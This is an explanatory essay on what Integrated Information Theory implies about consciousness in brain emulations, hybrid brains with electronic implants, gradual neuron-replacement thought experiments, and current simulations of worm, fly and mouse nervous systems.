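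A backup would still be possible, because technicians could store their measurements on an ordinary disk. Restoring it would require a free machine of the right kind, and the restored person would lose anything the last measurement had missed. Pausing the machine would also lose information. Memristors keep their settings without power, so long-term memories might survive. But the voltages holding the person's current thoughts would leak away within moments, so someone paused mid-sentence would probably wake up not knowing how to finish it.

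Under IIT, inactive units that could still respond contribute to experience, so a machine left on with no input and almost no activity might be fully conscious. Storing an emulated person without any experience would require turning off the power or preventing the units from changing state.

Editing the emulation would depend on what the designers had made adjustable. Adding a connection between two neurons in software means adding an entry to a list, but in hardware it requires a spare wire between the right two places. Because a brain forms new connections throughout life, a machine without enough spare wiring would gradually lose the ability to learn the way the original brain would have learned.

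Engineers could avoid some of these difficulties by first testing each change on a copy of the emulation running on a conventional computer. They could work through thousands of failed repairs this way, then apply the successful one to the physical machine. The failed tests would cause no suffering if IIT is right, but each one might hurt someone if the theory is wrong.

In *AIs are not people*, the AI researcher Taylor Belrose (2026) argues that AI can never be conscious because it is software that people can copy, reset and repeat, while living things change irreversibly and have no backups. IIT does not rule out consciousness in a system that can be copied or backed up. If engineers could read out every setting of a neuromorphic machine and build an exact duplicate, both machines would be conscious according to the theory. The difficulty of copying and backing up such a machine is therefore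 an engineering problem, which better manufacturing could reduce.

Hardware built to meet IIT's requirements would be hard to justify to anyone who rejected the theory. Software emulation on conventional computers would be cheaper, would behave just like the person, and could be copied to fifty machines within hours. A customer who believed that computation was sufficient for consciousness would be paying for billions of extra circuits to get a less convenient product.

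## What happens to experience when part of a living brain is replaced by electronics?

About a million people already have electronic implants that help them hear, and some advocates of uploading hope to replace a brain piece by piece until no living tissue remains. During the replacement, the person would have a hybrid brain, a living brain in which electronic parts do some of the work neurons did. Under IIT, exclusion determines whether those parts join the person's conscious complex, stay outside it or break it up.

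### When an implant joins the complex

To find the complexes in a hybrid brain, a theorist would calculate φs for every candidate system, pick the system with the highest value, discard everything that overlaps it, and repeat the search among the remaining units. The main candidates are the living brain alone, the implant alone and the two together. Nobody can calculate φs for a brain, so the values in this table are invented and only their order matters.

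| Implant | Living brain alone | Implant alone | Both together | Conscious systems according to IIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way sensor | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | The brain, and a trace in the implant |
| Computer in a two-way loop | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | The brain, and a trace in the implant |
| Brain-like patch with dense links | 9 | 3 | 10.5 | One subject that includes the patch |
| Large brain-like implant with weak links | 7 | 6 | 5 | Two subjects |
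| Small patch with very strong internal links | 9 | 12 | 10 | Two subjects |

The computer in the second row exchanges signals with the brain in both directions, but it doesn't become part of the person. For that, the brain and computer together would need a φs above 10, the brain's own value. Tononi and Koch give a calculated example of this kind, from an earlier version of the theory, in which five small groups of units each score 0.19 and the larger system they form scores only 0.03, so only the small groups are conscious.

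An implant outside the complex can still change what the person experiences, because its signals help to determine which state the complex is in. But the implant's own workings add nothing to that experience, because theorists hold everything outside the complex fixed as background conditions when they calculate its cause-effect power.

In the last row, the patch is tightly connected to the brain, and the two together have a higher φs than the brain alone. But the patch has an even higher φs by itself, so it becomes a separate subject and the person loses what that piece of cortex contributed. The patch's experience need not be rich, because richness depends on Φ rather than φs. Engineers who made the patch's internal connections too strong could therefore remove it from the person's mind and create a second subject that experiences very little.

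An implant can also divide the living tissue around it into two subjects. Suppose a conventional chip replaces a piece of cortex that linked two regions, and the regions score 6 and 5 on their own. If their remaining direct connections give them a joint score of 7, they still form one subject. If the joint score is only 4, they become two, even though the chip passes on every signal correctly.

### Split brains and joined brains

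The closest biological comparison is an operation for severe epilepsy. To stop seizures from spreading, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the cortex. In classic experiments after this surgery, researchers flashed a picture to the left of where the patient was looking, so that only the right hemisphere received it. The patient, speaking with the left hemisphere, would say they had seen nothing, while their left hand picked out the matching object.

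Tononi and Koch interpret this as two complexes in one skull. The one that speaks doesn't know that the other exists. To use made-up numbers, if the left hemisphere has a φs of 6 and the right has 5, the person remains one subject as long as the two together have a φs above 6. If it falls below 6, each hemisphere becomes a complex of its own.

Not everyone agrees that the operation creates two minds. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients and concluded that their perception had split but their consciousness had not. The patients could report whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of view, equally well by speaking or with either hand, but they could not compare shapes on opposite sides. A defender of IIT could reply that the hemispheres still exchange some information through deeper parts of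 the brain, which might be enough for coordinated answers but not for a single complex. That reply is hard to check without φs values for these patients.

Surgeons sometimes leave part of the bundle intact. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of a patient who had kept about a centimetre of it. Activity in the two hemispheres was still coordinated. If φs behaves similarly, a person could lose most of these fibres before becoming two subjects. But coordinated activity is not φs, and the scans can't show how many subjects there are.

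A patient's report could not confirm the sudden split that Tononi predicts as the fibres weaken. The signals between the hemispheres would barely change at the moment of the split, so the patient's speech and behaviour would barely change either. To confirm the split, researchers would need to measure integration inside the brain and already trust that it tracks experience.

In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2025), Koch told the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor that two linked brains would merge into one mind only past a certain number of connecting fibres. Until then, he would remain Christof while also seeing what Egnor saw, much as in virtual reality. Egnor pointed out that some conjoined twins already have connected brains, such as the Canadian sisters Krista and Tatiana Hogan. A bridge of tissue links the girls' brains, and their family reports that each can see through the other's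 eyes, but they have separate personalities and talk to each other as two people. Their case fits the first stage Koch describes and shows that brains can share sensations without merging. It provides no evidence that more fibres would merge them.

### Devices that supply the senses

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them to the auditory nerve through up to 22 electrodes. The nerve has about 30,000 fibres, so the signal is crude. Many users can follow speech in a quiet room, but music sounds poor to them.

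IIT places a hearing implant outside the complex, along with the rest of the sensory pathway. The user's experience of sound is therefore as real as anyone else's. They hear less well because the implant's signal is poor, and since that signal affects the rest of the brain, they can notice the loss and complain about it.

Retinal implants work in a similar way. Holz and colleagues (2025), in *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested a two-millimetre chip called PRIMA in 38 people who had lost their central vision to age-related disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sends images to the chip as infrared light, and its 378 pixels stimulate the surviving cells of the retina. Of the 32 people assessed after a year, 26 scored meaningfully better on a standard letter chart.

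Fernández and colleagues (2021) bypassed the eye by implanting 96 electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex for six months. Stimulating several electrodes at once made her see simple shapes and some letters. The electrodes may touch neurons that belong to the complex, but the device sends signals to the brain and receives none back that would integrate it into the complex. IIT therefore predicts that her brain produced the experience and the electronics only triggered it.

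### Devices that read the brain or help it remember

Speech and movement implants carry signals out of the brain. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with motor neurone disease who had 256 electrodes implanted in his speech-related cortex. Over eight months, a computer turned his attempts to speak into text with 97.5 per cent accuracy, at about 32 words a minute and from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Under IIT, he is conscious of trying to speak, and the computer that decodes the attempt is not part of that experience.

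Some devices both read signals from the brain and send signals back. Flesher and colleagues (2021) gave a paralysed man a robotic arm that he controlled from his motor cortex, and used the arm's touch sensors to stimulate the part of his cortex that feels his hand. With touch, his median time for picking up and moving objects fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The man and the machine affected each other, so the pair may have had some integrated information. But the link had a few hundred electrodes at most, compared with the 200 million fibres between the hemispheres, and its signals passed through ordinary computers, so IIT would treat the arm as a tool. Koch made a similar point to GeekWire about the company Neuralink, comparing a computer connected to the brain to a search engine in one's head.

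A memory prosthesis comes closer to replacing what neurons do. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson et al., 2018) reports a test in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. The team recorded how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in the next while a patient memorised pictures. They fitted a mathematical model to these recordings, then stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted. Memory scores rose by 37 per cent over the patient's baseline in a short-term test and by 35 per cent after a longer delay.

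In a 2024 follow-up, the same group tried to strengthen 14 patients' memories of particular kinds of picture. Stimulation changed performance in about 22 per cent of cases, sometimes for the worse. In both experiments, stimulation assisted a hippocampus that still worked rather than replacing it.

If engineers replaced the whole hippocampus with a chip, IIT's prediction would depend on whether the hippocampus belongs to the complex. People who lose it on both sides are still awake and aware, although they can't form lasting memories of events. Tononi and Koch argue that circuits can leave the complex and return to it without being part of it. If the hippocampus is such a circuit, someone with an artificial one would consciously remember their holidays as before, because the recollection happens in the cortex and the chip would only store or retrieve the details.

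### A patch of artificial cortex

None of these devices replaces the densely connected cortex towards the back of the brain, which is the most important tissue according to IIT. Suppose surgeons remove the area that a patient, Clara, needs to see colour, and install a conventional chip. The chip sends the rest of her brain exactly the signals the lost neurons would have sent.

According to IIT, Clara no longer experiences colour, because the units that specified it have gone and the chip can't take their place in the complex. But she still sorts her red socks from her green ones, admires sunsets, and says nothing has changed if someone asks. She behaves as before because every neuron outside the patch, including those that control her speech, receives the same signals.

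She couldn't notice the loss privately either, at least in any way that affected her brain. If noticing means that neurons start to respond differently, the chip's design rules it out. If noticing is a feeling, then according to IIT it must be part of her Φ-structure, which no longer contains the colours she would need for the comparison. If the neurons involved in judging her vision lie within the complex, she may even experience thinking that nothing has changed.

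Real brain damage offers only a partial comparison, because Clara would pass every colour test. Some people who lose the brain's colour areas don't realise that anything is missing, but they fail these tests, so other people can discover the problem.

If the surgeons used a patch of physical artificial neurons with the right connections and noise, IIT would predict no loss of experience, but Clara would say the same thing in both cases.

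### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

Gradual uploading repeats Clara's operation across the whole brain. It could be done in two ways. In the first, a small device replaces each neuron and connects directly to that neuron's neighbours. If each device responds with the same probabilities as the neuron did and counts as a single integrated unit, the brain's transition table stays the same. IIT then predicts that experience continues unchanged from the first replacement to the last.

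The second method, which produces Tononi's twin in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, replaces each neuron with only a radio link. The link sends the neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which works out the response and sends it back. Once the computer has taken over two connected neurons, it also takes over the connection between them.

Replacing each neuron with a tiny conventional processor would fall between the two methods. This would keep the brain's wiring, but a processor whose own parts were poorly integrated would not count as a unit under IIT.

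Shanahan thinks the radio method leaves three possibilities: consciousness vanishes suddenly, fades gradually or persists. Functionalists expect it to persist, and he concludes that Tononi and Koch must expect it to fade. Exclusion complicates the prediction. The values below are again invented and are for the living neurons that remain.

| Neurons moved to the computer | All living neurons | Left part alone | Right part alone | Conscious systems in the brain |
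|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 5 | One |
| 20% | 8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | One, with less experience |
| 40% | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | Two |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Two faint remnants |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

On IIT, experience becomes poorer at first, but somewhere between 20 and 40 per cent replacement, one subject abruptly becomes two. The order of replacement also matters. If surgeons began with the visual cortex, the person would lose visual experience while sounds stayed as rich as ever. Experience would therefore disappear piece by piece and occasionally split, rather than fade evenly.

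### Chalmers and Cerullo on fading experience

Chalmers used this replacement scenario to argue that experience depends on functional organisation. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience, he imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe says the players' uniforms are bright red, which they are, but he experiences only a faint pink. He is awake, rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about everything he feels. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. He also finds it implausible that replacing a single neuron could make all experience disappear, so he concludes that experience would probably persist throughout the replacement.

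Cerullo's *The Problem with Phi* (2015) turns the argument against IIT. He imagines keeping the parts of the replacement devices that act on other neurons, while a conventional computer, linked by radio, does the devices' calculations. The computer runs a program in which signals only travel forwards, so he says that the hybrid has no integrated information. But as long as the devices in the brain send signals to the computer and receive signals back, the hybrid contains physical loops, and its φs might be above zero. It would probably still be very low, which is enough for his argument.

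Cerullo also uses Chalmers' second version of the story, in which surgeons keep the neurons and install a switch that passes control back and forth between them and the computer. Under IIT, colours should vanish or reappear each time someone flips the switch, while the person keeps talking without noticing. Cerullo thinks this is especially awkward for IIT because one of its axioms is that experience is unified. However, the axiom concerns the unity of an experience at one moment and doesn't require one moment to resemble the next.

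*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* presents the problem as a separation of experience from thought, in which the subject's experience changes while their functional organisation, and apparently their thinking, stays the same. IIT's proponents can deny that the thinking stays the same. Tononi and Boly hold that the meaning of an experience is its feeling, and that thoughts, reasons and decisions are contents of experience. On this view, Joe loses some of his thoughts as well as his colours as his complex shrinks. By the end, his mouth still produces sentences about red uniforms, but there is no subject left to believe them. So even if Joe is at some point fully rational but mistaken about everything, he does not stay that way for long.

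This reply works best for the late stages. Early on, when surgeons have replaced only his colour area, nearly all of Joe's complex is intact and he can still think clearly, yet he would be wrong about something as obvious as whether he sees colour. IIT's proponents have to accept that this can happen. They can at least say that introspection evolved in the absence of devices that perfectly imitate part of the cortex, so there is no reason to expect it to detect one.

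Sudden change is less of a problem for the theory's proponents, because the theory predicts it. Replacing one neuron could divide a complex that was close to its threshold, just as one more degree of heat can make water boil. But that neuron would matter only because of the replacements before it.

### Could someone test a chip on themselves?

Schneider, who helped devise the behavioural test that every faithful emulation would pass, has also proposed a test that uses a hybrid brain. In *Artificial You* (2019), she suggests that surgeons use a chip to replace a part of someone's brain that supports conscious experience, then ask the patient whether anything is missing. If the patient reports that some part of experience has gone, that kind of chip can't support consciousness. If patients keep reporting normal experience, the chip may be able to support it.

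A complaint would be useful, though it might only mean that the chip was sending the wrong signals. A report of no loss would be much harder to interpret. Clara would give that report with either kind of patch, so it can't distinguish a chip that supports experience from one that doesn't. Udell and Schwitzgebel also note that a chip that reproduces the right functions will produce the right introspective reports. For someone deciding whether to upload, the test is most informative about faulty chips, which careful engineering could identify without it.

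In *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (2022), the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes replacing one hemisphere of the brain with a machine, connected to the living hemisphere through an interface that takes over from the corpus callosum. Each hemisphere normally handles the opposite side of the visual field, yet people see one continuous scene. Watanabe argues that if a person connected to the machine also saw both sides, the machine must be conscious and have joined its experience to theirs. Memories could then pass into the machine, and the person might continue there after the living hemisphere died.

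IIT predicts three different outcomes for his experiment:

- If the machine is a conventional computer, the person sees only half the scene.
- If it is suitable neuromorphic hardware with a weak link to the brain, there are two subjects, each with half.
- If it is suitable hardware with a strong enough link, one subject sees everything.

Only the third outcome would give Watanabe what he wants. But if the machine faithfully reproduced the missing hemisphere's signals, the living hemisphere would respond the same way in all three cases, and the person would report a complete scene each time. Watanabe's experiment is more ambitious than Schneider's, but it relies on the same kind of report. It could still reveal a badly designed interface. If IIT is true, the third outcome would also let someone's experience extend into a machine before their brain died, whereas with a conventional computer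 their experience would end when the living hemisphere died.

### How small an addition could change who is conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that exclusion has a stranger consequence. As Cerullo reports it, someone could lose consciousness the moment a tiny organism became part of their brain, because the brain and the organism would form a larger conscious system that took priority. In *Reply to Kammerer* (2016), Schwitzgebel traces the example to the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1978 imagined a traveller inhaling a tiny conscious creature whose behaviour became part of her brain's normal working. A microscopic implant would raise the same problem.

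Suppose the traveller's brain scores 10 and adding the creature raises this to 10.1. The old complex no longer counts as a complex, but the new one contains all the same neurons and has almost the same Φ-structure. It would be misleading to say that she had lost consciousness, because a conscious subject very like her remains. Whether that subject is her depends on how much a complex can change and still be the same subject.

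The objection is stronger if the larger system is very different from her. Imagine that engineers gradually connect her brain to a vast neuromorphic network that scores 9 by itself. When the combined system scores 9.9, there are two subjects. One more connection raises the score to 10.1, and the experience of a single enormous mind replaces hers. That connection is tiny, but it could have this effect only because thousands or millions of others were already in place. A system held together by one connection would have an obvious weak point and a very low φs. The case is therefore less absurd than a stray creature ending someone's consciousness, although she might go on talking as if nothing had happened.

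In *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution*, Fallon and Blackmon (2021) explain why many philosophers would still object. Two units that belong to a larger complex have no experience of their own, while an exact physical duplicate of the pair, receiving the same inputs elsewhere, might be conscious. Whether something is conscious then seems to depend on how it compares with its surroundings, and could change when only the surroundings do. In a hybrid brain, the same living tissue could be a subject at one time and only part of one at another.

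IIT's proponents might answer that the pair inside the larger complex doesn't exist as an entity in its own right, so it can't be an unconscious duplicate. Fallon and Blackmon think that proponents can give this answer, but that it raises a problem. According to IIT, subsets of a complex also have cause-effect power, and such power is the mark of existence. Proponents would have to explain how a conscious whole can consist of parts that don't strictly exist.

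The threshold matters to anyone designing an implant, whichever side of this argument is right. A conventional computer poses little risk of absorbing its user, because under IIT it breaks up into many tiny entities, which Tononi and Boly call "ontological dust". A large brain-like implant could absorb its user. If IIT is right, an engineer who strengthened the implant's connections might end one subject and start another, and would have to infer this from the circuit diagram.

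## What do today's simulations of worms, flies and cortex show about consciousness?

Researchers now have wiring diagrams for the nervous systems of two adult animals, the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and have turned both into working models. They have also simulated a mouse's cortex, although nobody has mapped all of its wiring. These models are the closest things yet to whole brain emulation. Nearly all of them run on conventional computers, and IIT implies that such models do not share any experiences the animals may have.

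None of the models is a finished emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli et al.) counts a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. It rates existing models on ten features, and none scored highly on all of them.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The first map of the worm's nervous system, from 1986, combined tissue from several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals and found that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

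OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, combines the worm's connectome with models of ion channels and a simulated body. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated the rest from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a scent or learn.

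BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes this loop. It places a worm with 96 muscles in simulated fluid, and what the worm senses affects its neurons. The model has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel. Zhao's team checked five of the neuron models against electrical recordings from real cells, then used those five models to set the parameters of the others. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does, and the correlations between its neurons resemble those recorded in living worms. The similar correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because the team adjusted the connections until the network reproduced the recorded activity.

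BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons. Like every other worm model, it also leaves out the worm's more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapses. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the heads of living worms and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. Applying either IIT or computational functionalism requires knowing how neurons affect one another, which even a complete connectome doesn't fully describe.

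### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly's brain is several hundred times larger than the worm's. Researchers imaged slices of an adult female's brain with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its errors. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes FlyWire, the resulting map. The map covers the central brain and both optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes.

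In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron is a single voltage that rises or falls as signals arrive and otherwise drifts back to −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and passes a signal to the neurons it connects to. The signal's strength depends on the number of synapses between the two neurons, and its sign depends on whether the firing neuron is thought to excite or inhibit others.

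The team had to fit only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the simulated brain. They set it using the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons then activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron responded in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

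In the largest test of the model, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and recorded whether the proboscis extended.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, so always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, including some about grooming, 91 per cent were correct. Without the 106-type experiment, the figure is 84 per cent.

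The model's errors help show what it lacks. One type of neuron extends the proboscis in real flies, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that normally holds back a third. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until activated, which leaves no activity to inhibit. Another error involved a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides, which the model omits along with hunger and other internal states. Even strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons leaves all but 455 of the simulated brain's neurons silent.

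### Eon's fly and the word "upload"

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, described "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more cautious account. The company combined Shiu's brain model with existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the simulated body touches or tastes into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, and uses the result to steer the body.

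The brain model only partly controls the simulated fly's movement. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon Systems uses a handful of them. Activity in one pair makes the simulated fly turn, for example, and activity in another makes it walk forwards. The engineers set by hand how strongly each affects movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The visual system also runs, but the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

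The simulated fly's lifelike walk is poor evidence that its brain model is accurate. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to make a different simulated fly walk and fly realistically, without any model of a fly's brain.

Media reports have also confused the accuracy figures. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits Eon's fly with "91% behavior accuracy", but that is Shiu's figure for a brain model that had no body. Eon's own account gives no accuracy figure for the embodied fly.

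R. Hart responded to the announcement in The Verge with an article titled "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer", which *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites. The objection is fair, because uploading would mean copying a particular fly, and even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. Eon reports no comparison between its model and the fly whose brain supplied the map, and it is too late to make one because that fly was killed for the scan. The model can also barely learn, so it couldn't acquire new habits as a living fly would.

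In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a better map in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives the total as 166,700 neurons, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so a simulation could use the fly's own wiring for the links that Eon had to choose by hand.

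Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined them and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies, virtual fly brains are not conscious" (Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The creator of the Beat Saber video admitted that the fly had been trained on one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added so much trainable software that the connectome hardly mattered. Mineault also points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties.

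### Mouse cortex

The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and researchers have had to choose between simulating a tiny part of it with its real wiring and simulating a large part with estimated wiring.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), from the MICrONS project, describes a map of one cubic millimetre of a single mouse's cortex, about 0.2 per cent of its brain. That volume contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before removing the tissue, the researchers showed the mouse videos and recorded the responses of more than 70,000 of its neurons, so the wiring and activity data come from the same animal, which is rare.

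*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial neural network that learned to predict how neurons in the MICrONS dataset respond to videos. It learned from recordings of the neurons' activity, not from their wiring. It can predict what a neuron will do without reproducing the causes, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

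A team from Japan and the United States took the second approach, using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The neurons are far more detailed than the fly's. Each has many compartments, and each compartment has its own flow of ions and changes in voltage, as the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* explains. But the data came from general databases of cell types and connections, so the model doesn't represent any particular mouse. The institute's video shows the cortex at rest. In a news release that GeekWire quotes, Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, called the simulation "a technical milestone" on the way to larger models. The project shows that a computer can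 run a model of this size, but not that the model matches an animal.

### The distance to a human brain

Computers can already simulate networks as large as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, a number at the lower end of estimates for the human brain.

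Scientists don't yet have the data to emulate a human brain. Lu's team took their wiring from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each of which can hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and the first release included only 104 fully checked neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. They also expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain. Emulating a person will therefore require working out how neurons behave from their structure, which scientists can learn to do in small animals.

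The number of neurons in a simulation is also a poor guide to whether it is conscious. An earlier Japanese project simulated 68 billion neurons of the human cerebellum, but according to IIT, the cerebellum is outside the conscious complex even in a living brain.

### What the theories imply about a simulated fly

IIT doesn't require a cortex or a large brain. A fly has some experience if its neurons form a complex, but a conventional computer simulating the fly does not have that experience. Adding neuropeptides, learning or a better body would change only the program. Running the model on Intel's neuromorphic chip, as in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), would probably make no difference, because many simulated neurons share each of the chip's circuits.

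A computational functionalist has to decide which computations matter and then check whether the model performs them. Suppose consciousness requires only an up-to-date internal record of where the animal is and which way it faces. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, and Shiu and colleagues mention a model similar to theirs that accurately reproduced the ring's activity. On this view, a simulated fly might already have part of what consciousness requires. If consciousness also requires learning and states such as hunger, Eon's fly isn't conscious. If it requires abilities that no fly has, neither the fly nor its simulation is conscious.

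| View | Living fly | Eon's fly | Perfect simulation on a conventional computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | Conscious if its neurons form a complex | Doesn't share the fly's experience | Doesn't share the fly's experience |
| Functionalism with undemanding requirements | Conscious | Possibly conscious | Conscious |
| Functionalism that requires learning and internal states | Conscious | Not conscious | Conscious |
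| Functionalism that requires more than a fly can do | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

A proponent of IIT and most functionalists can therefore agree with Mineault that today's virtual flies are not conscious. They disagree about what would happen if the models kept improving. Some functionalists think a simulation could eventually become as conscious as the animal it models, which is a reason to be careful about how people treat simulated animals.

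### Why a better match would not settle the question

Suppose a future simulation avoids heat, learns from it and remembers it exactly as a real fly does. A functionalist who thinks flies are conscious would conclude that the simulation is too. IIT's proponents would expect the same behaviour from an unconscious computer, so it would give them no reason to change their minds. Flies also can't describe their experience, so researchers would lack even the disputed evidence that a human emulation's testimony would provide.

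If a simulated fly behaved differently from a real one, that wouldn't be evidence for IIT. The theory's proponents accept that a conventional computer could in principle imitate a brain perfectly, so the mismatch would only show that the model is incomplete.

Zanichelli and colleagues warn that behaviour alone can't confirm that an emulation reproduces the brain's mechanisms. Matching the activity of neurons is a stricter test, but models with different settings can produce similar activity. Researchers can rule out some of these models by silencing or activating the same neurons in the animal and the model, as Shiu's team did. If the two respond alike every time, the model probably has the right organisation. That would satisfy a functionalist and come close to meeting Kanai and Ma's criterion that every intervention must have matching consequences. IIT's proponents would still want to examine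 the computer's hardware.

### Integrated information in anaesthetised flies

Researchers have applied IIT's mathematics to living flies, though only to a few signals at a time. Leung, Cohen and colleagues inserted a thin probe with a row of electrodes into the brains of 13 flies (*Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila melanogaster*, 2021). They recorded each fly awake and again under isoflurane, an anaesthetic.

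Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Leung's team reduced every signal to two values, high and low, and analysed four signals at a time. Four such signals have only 16 possible joint states, so the team could estimate from the recordings how often each state followed each of the others. They used an earlier version of IIT to calculate how much integrated information each of the 15 possible subsets of the signals contributed.

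In awake flies, many subsets of the signals contributed to a rich structure, which collapsed into isolated clusters under anaesthesia. The full pattern of contributions distinguished awake flies from anaesthetised ones more accurately than Φ, the single number that summarises it. The results suggest that signals in the fly's brain travel in loops, because a purely one-way network could not have produced such structures.

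IIT predicts a collapse of this kind when an animal loses consciousness. But anaesthesia changes almost everything about a brain's activity, and many simpler measures fall too, so the experiment only modestly favours IIT over its rivals. It also doesn't show that an awake fly has experiences.

The figures also don't come close to measuring the Φ of a fly. IIT defines its quantities by what would happen if someone put the system into each of its possible states, whereas Leung's team observed only the states that occurred naturally. Two signals can rise and fall together because a third influences both, and an observer could mistakenly conclude that one influences the other. The team also didn't search the brain for the set of neurons with the highest φs, which is necessary to find a complex.

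A good enough simulation would pass the same test. If it reproduced the fly's electrical activity, its simulated electrodes would give the same values as real ones, and those values would collapse under a simulated anaesthetic. According to IIT, the values would describe the fly that the program represents, and researchers would have to analyse the computer's transistors to find out whether the computer was conscious.

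### Analysing an animal and its simulation side by side

Findlay and colleagues compared a computer with an invented system of four units. Researchers could make the same comparison with a real animal that has a small, fully mapped nervous system. They would use the same version of the theory to estimate the integrated information of the animal's neurons and of the computer circuits simulating them.

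An exact calculation is infeasible because the worm's 302 neurons would have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ possible states even if each could only be on or off. As a first step, researchers could use the connectome to rule out neurons that only send or only receive signals, because φs is zero if any unit in a system can't both affect all the others and be affected by them, directly or indirectly. Software could then find the largest group of neurons with paths in both directions between every pair, even in the fly. This group would be provisional, since neuropeptides might add paths that the connectome doesn't show.

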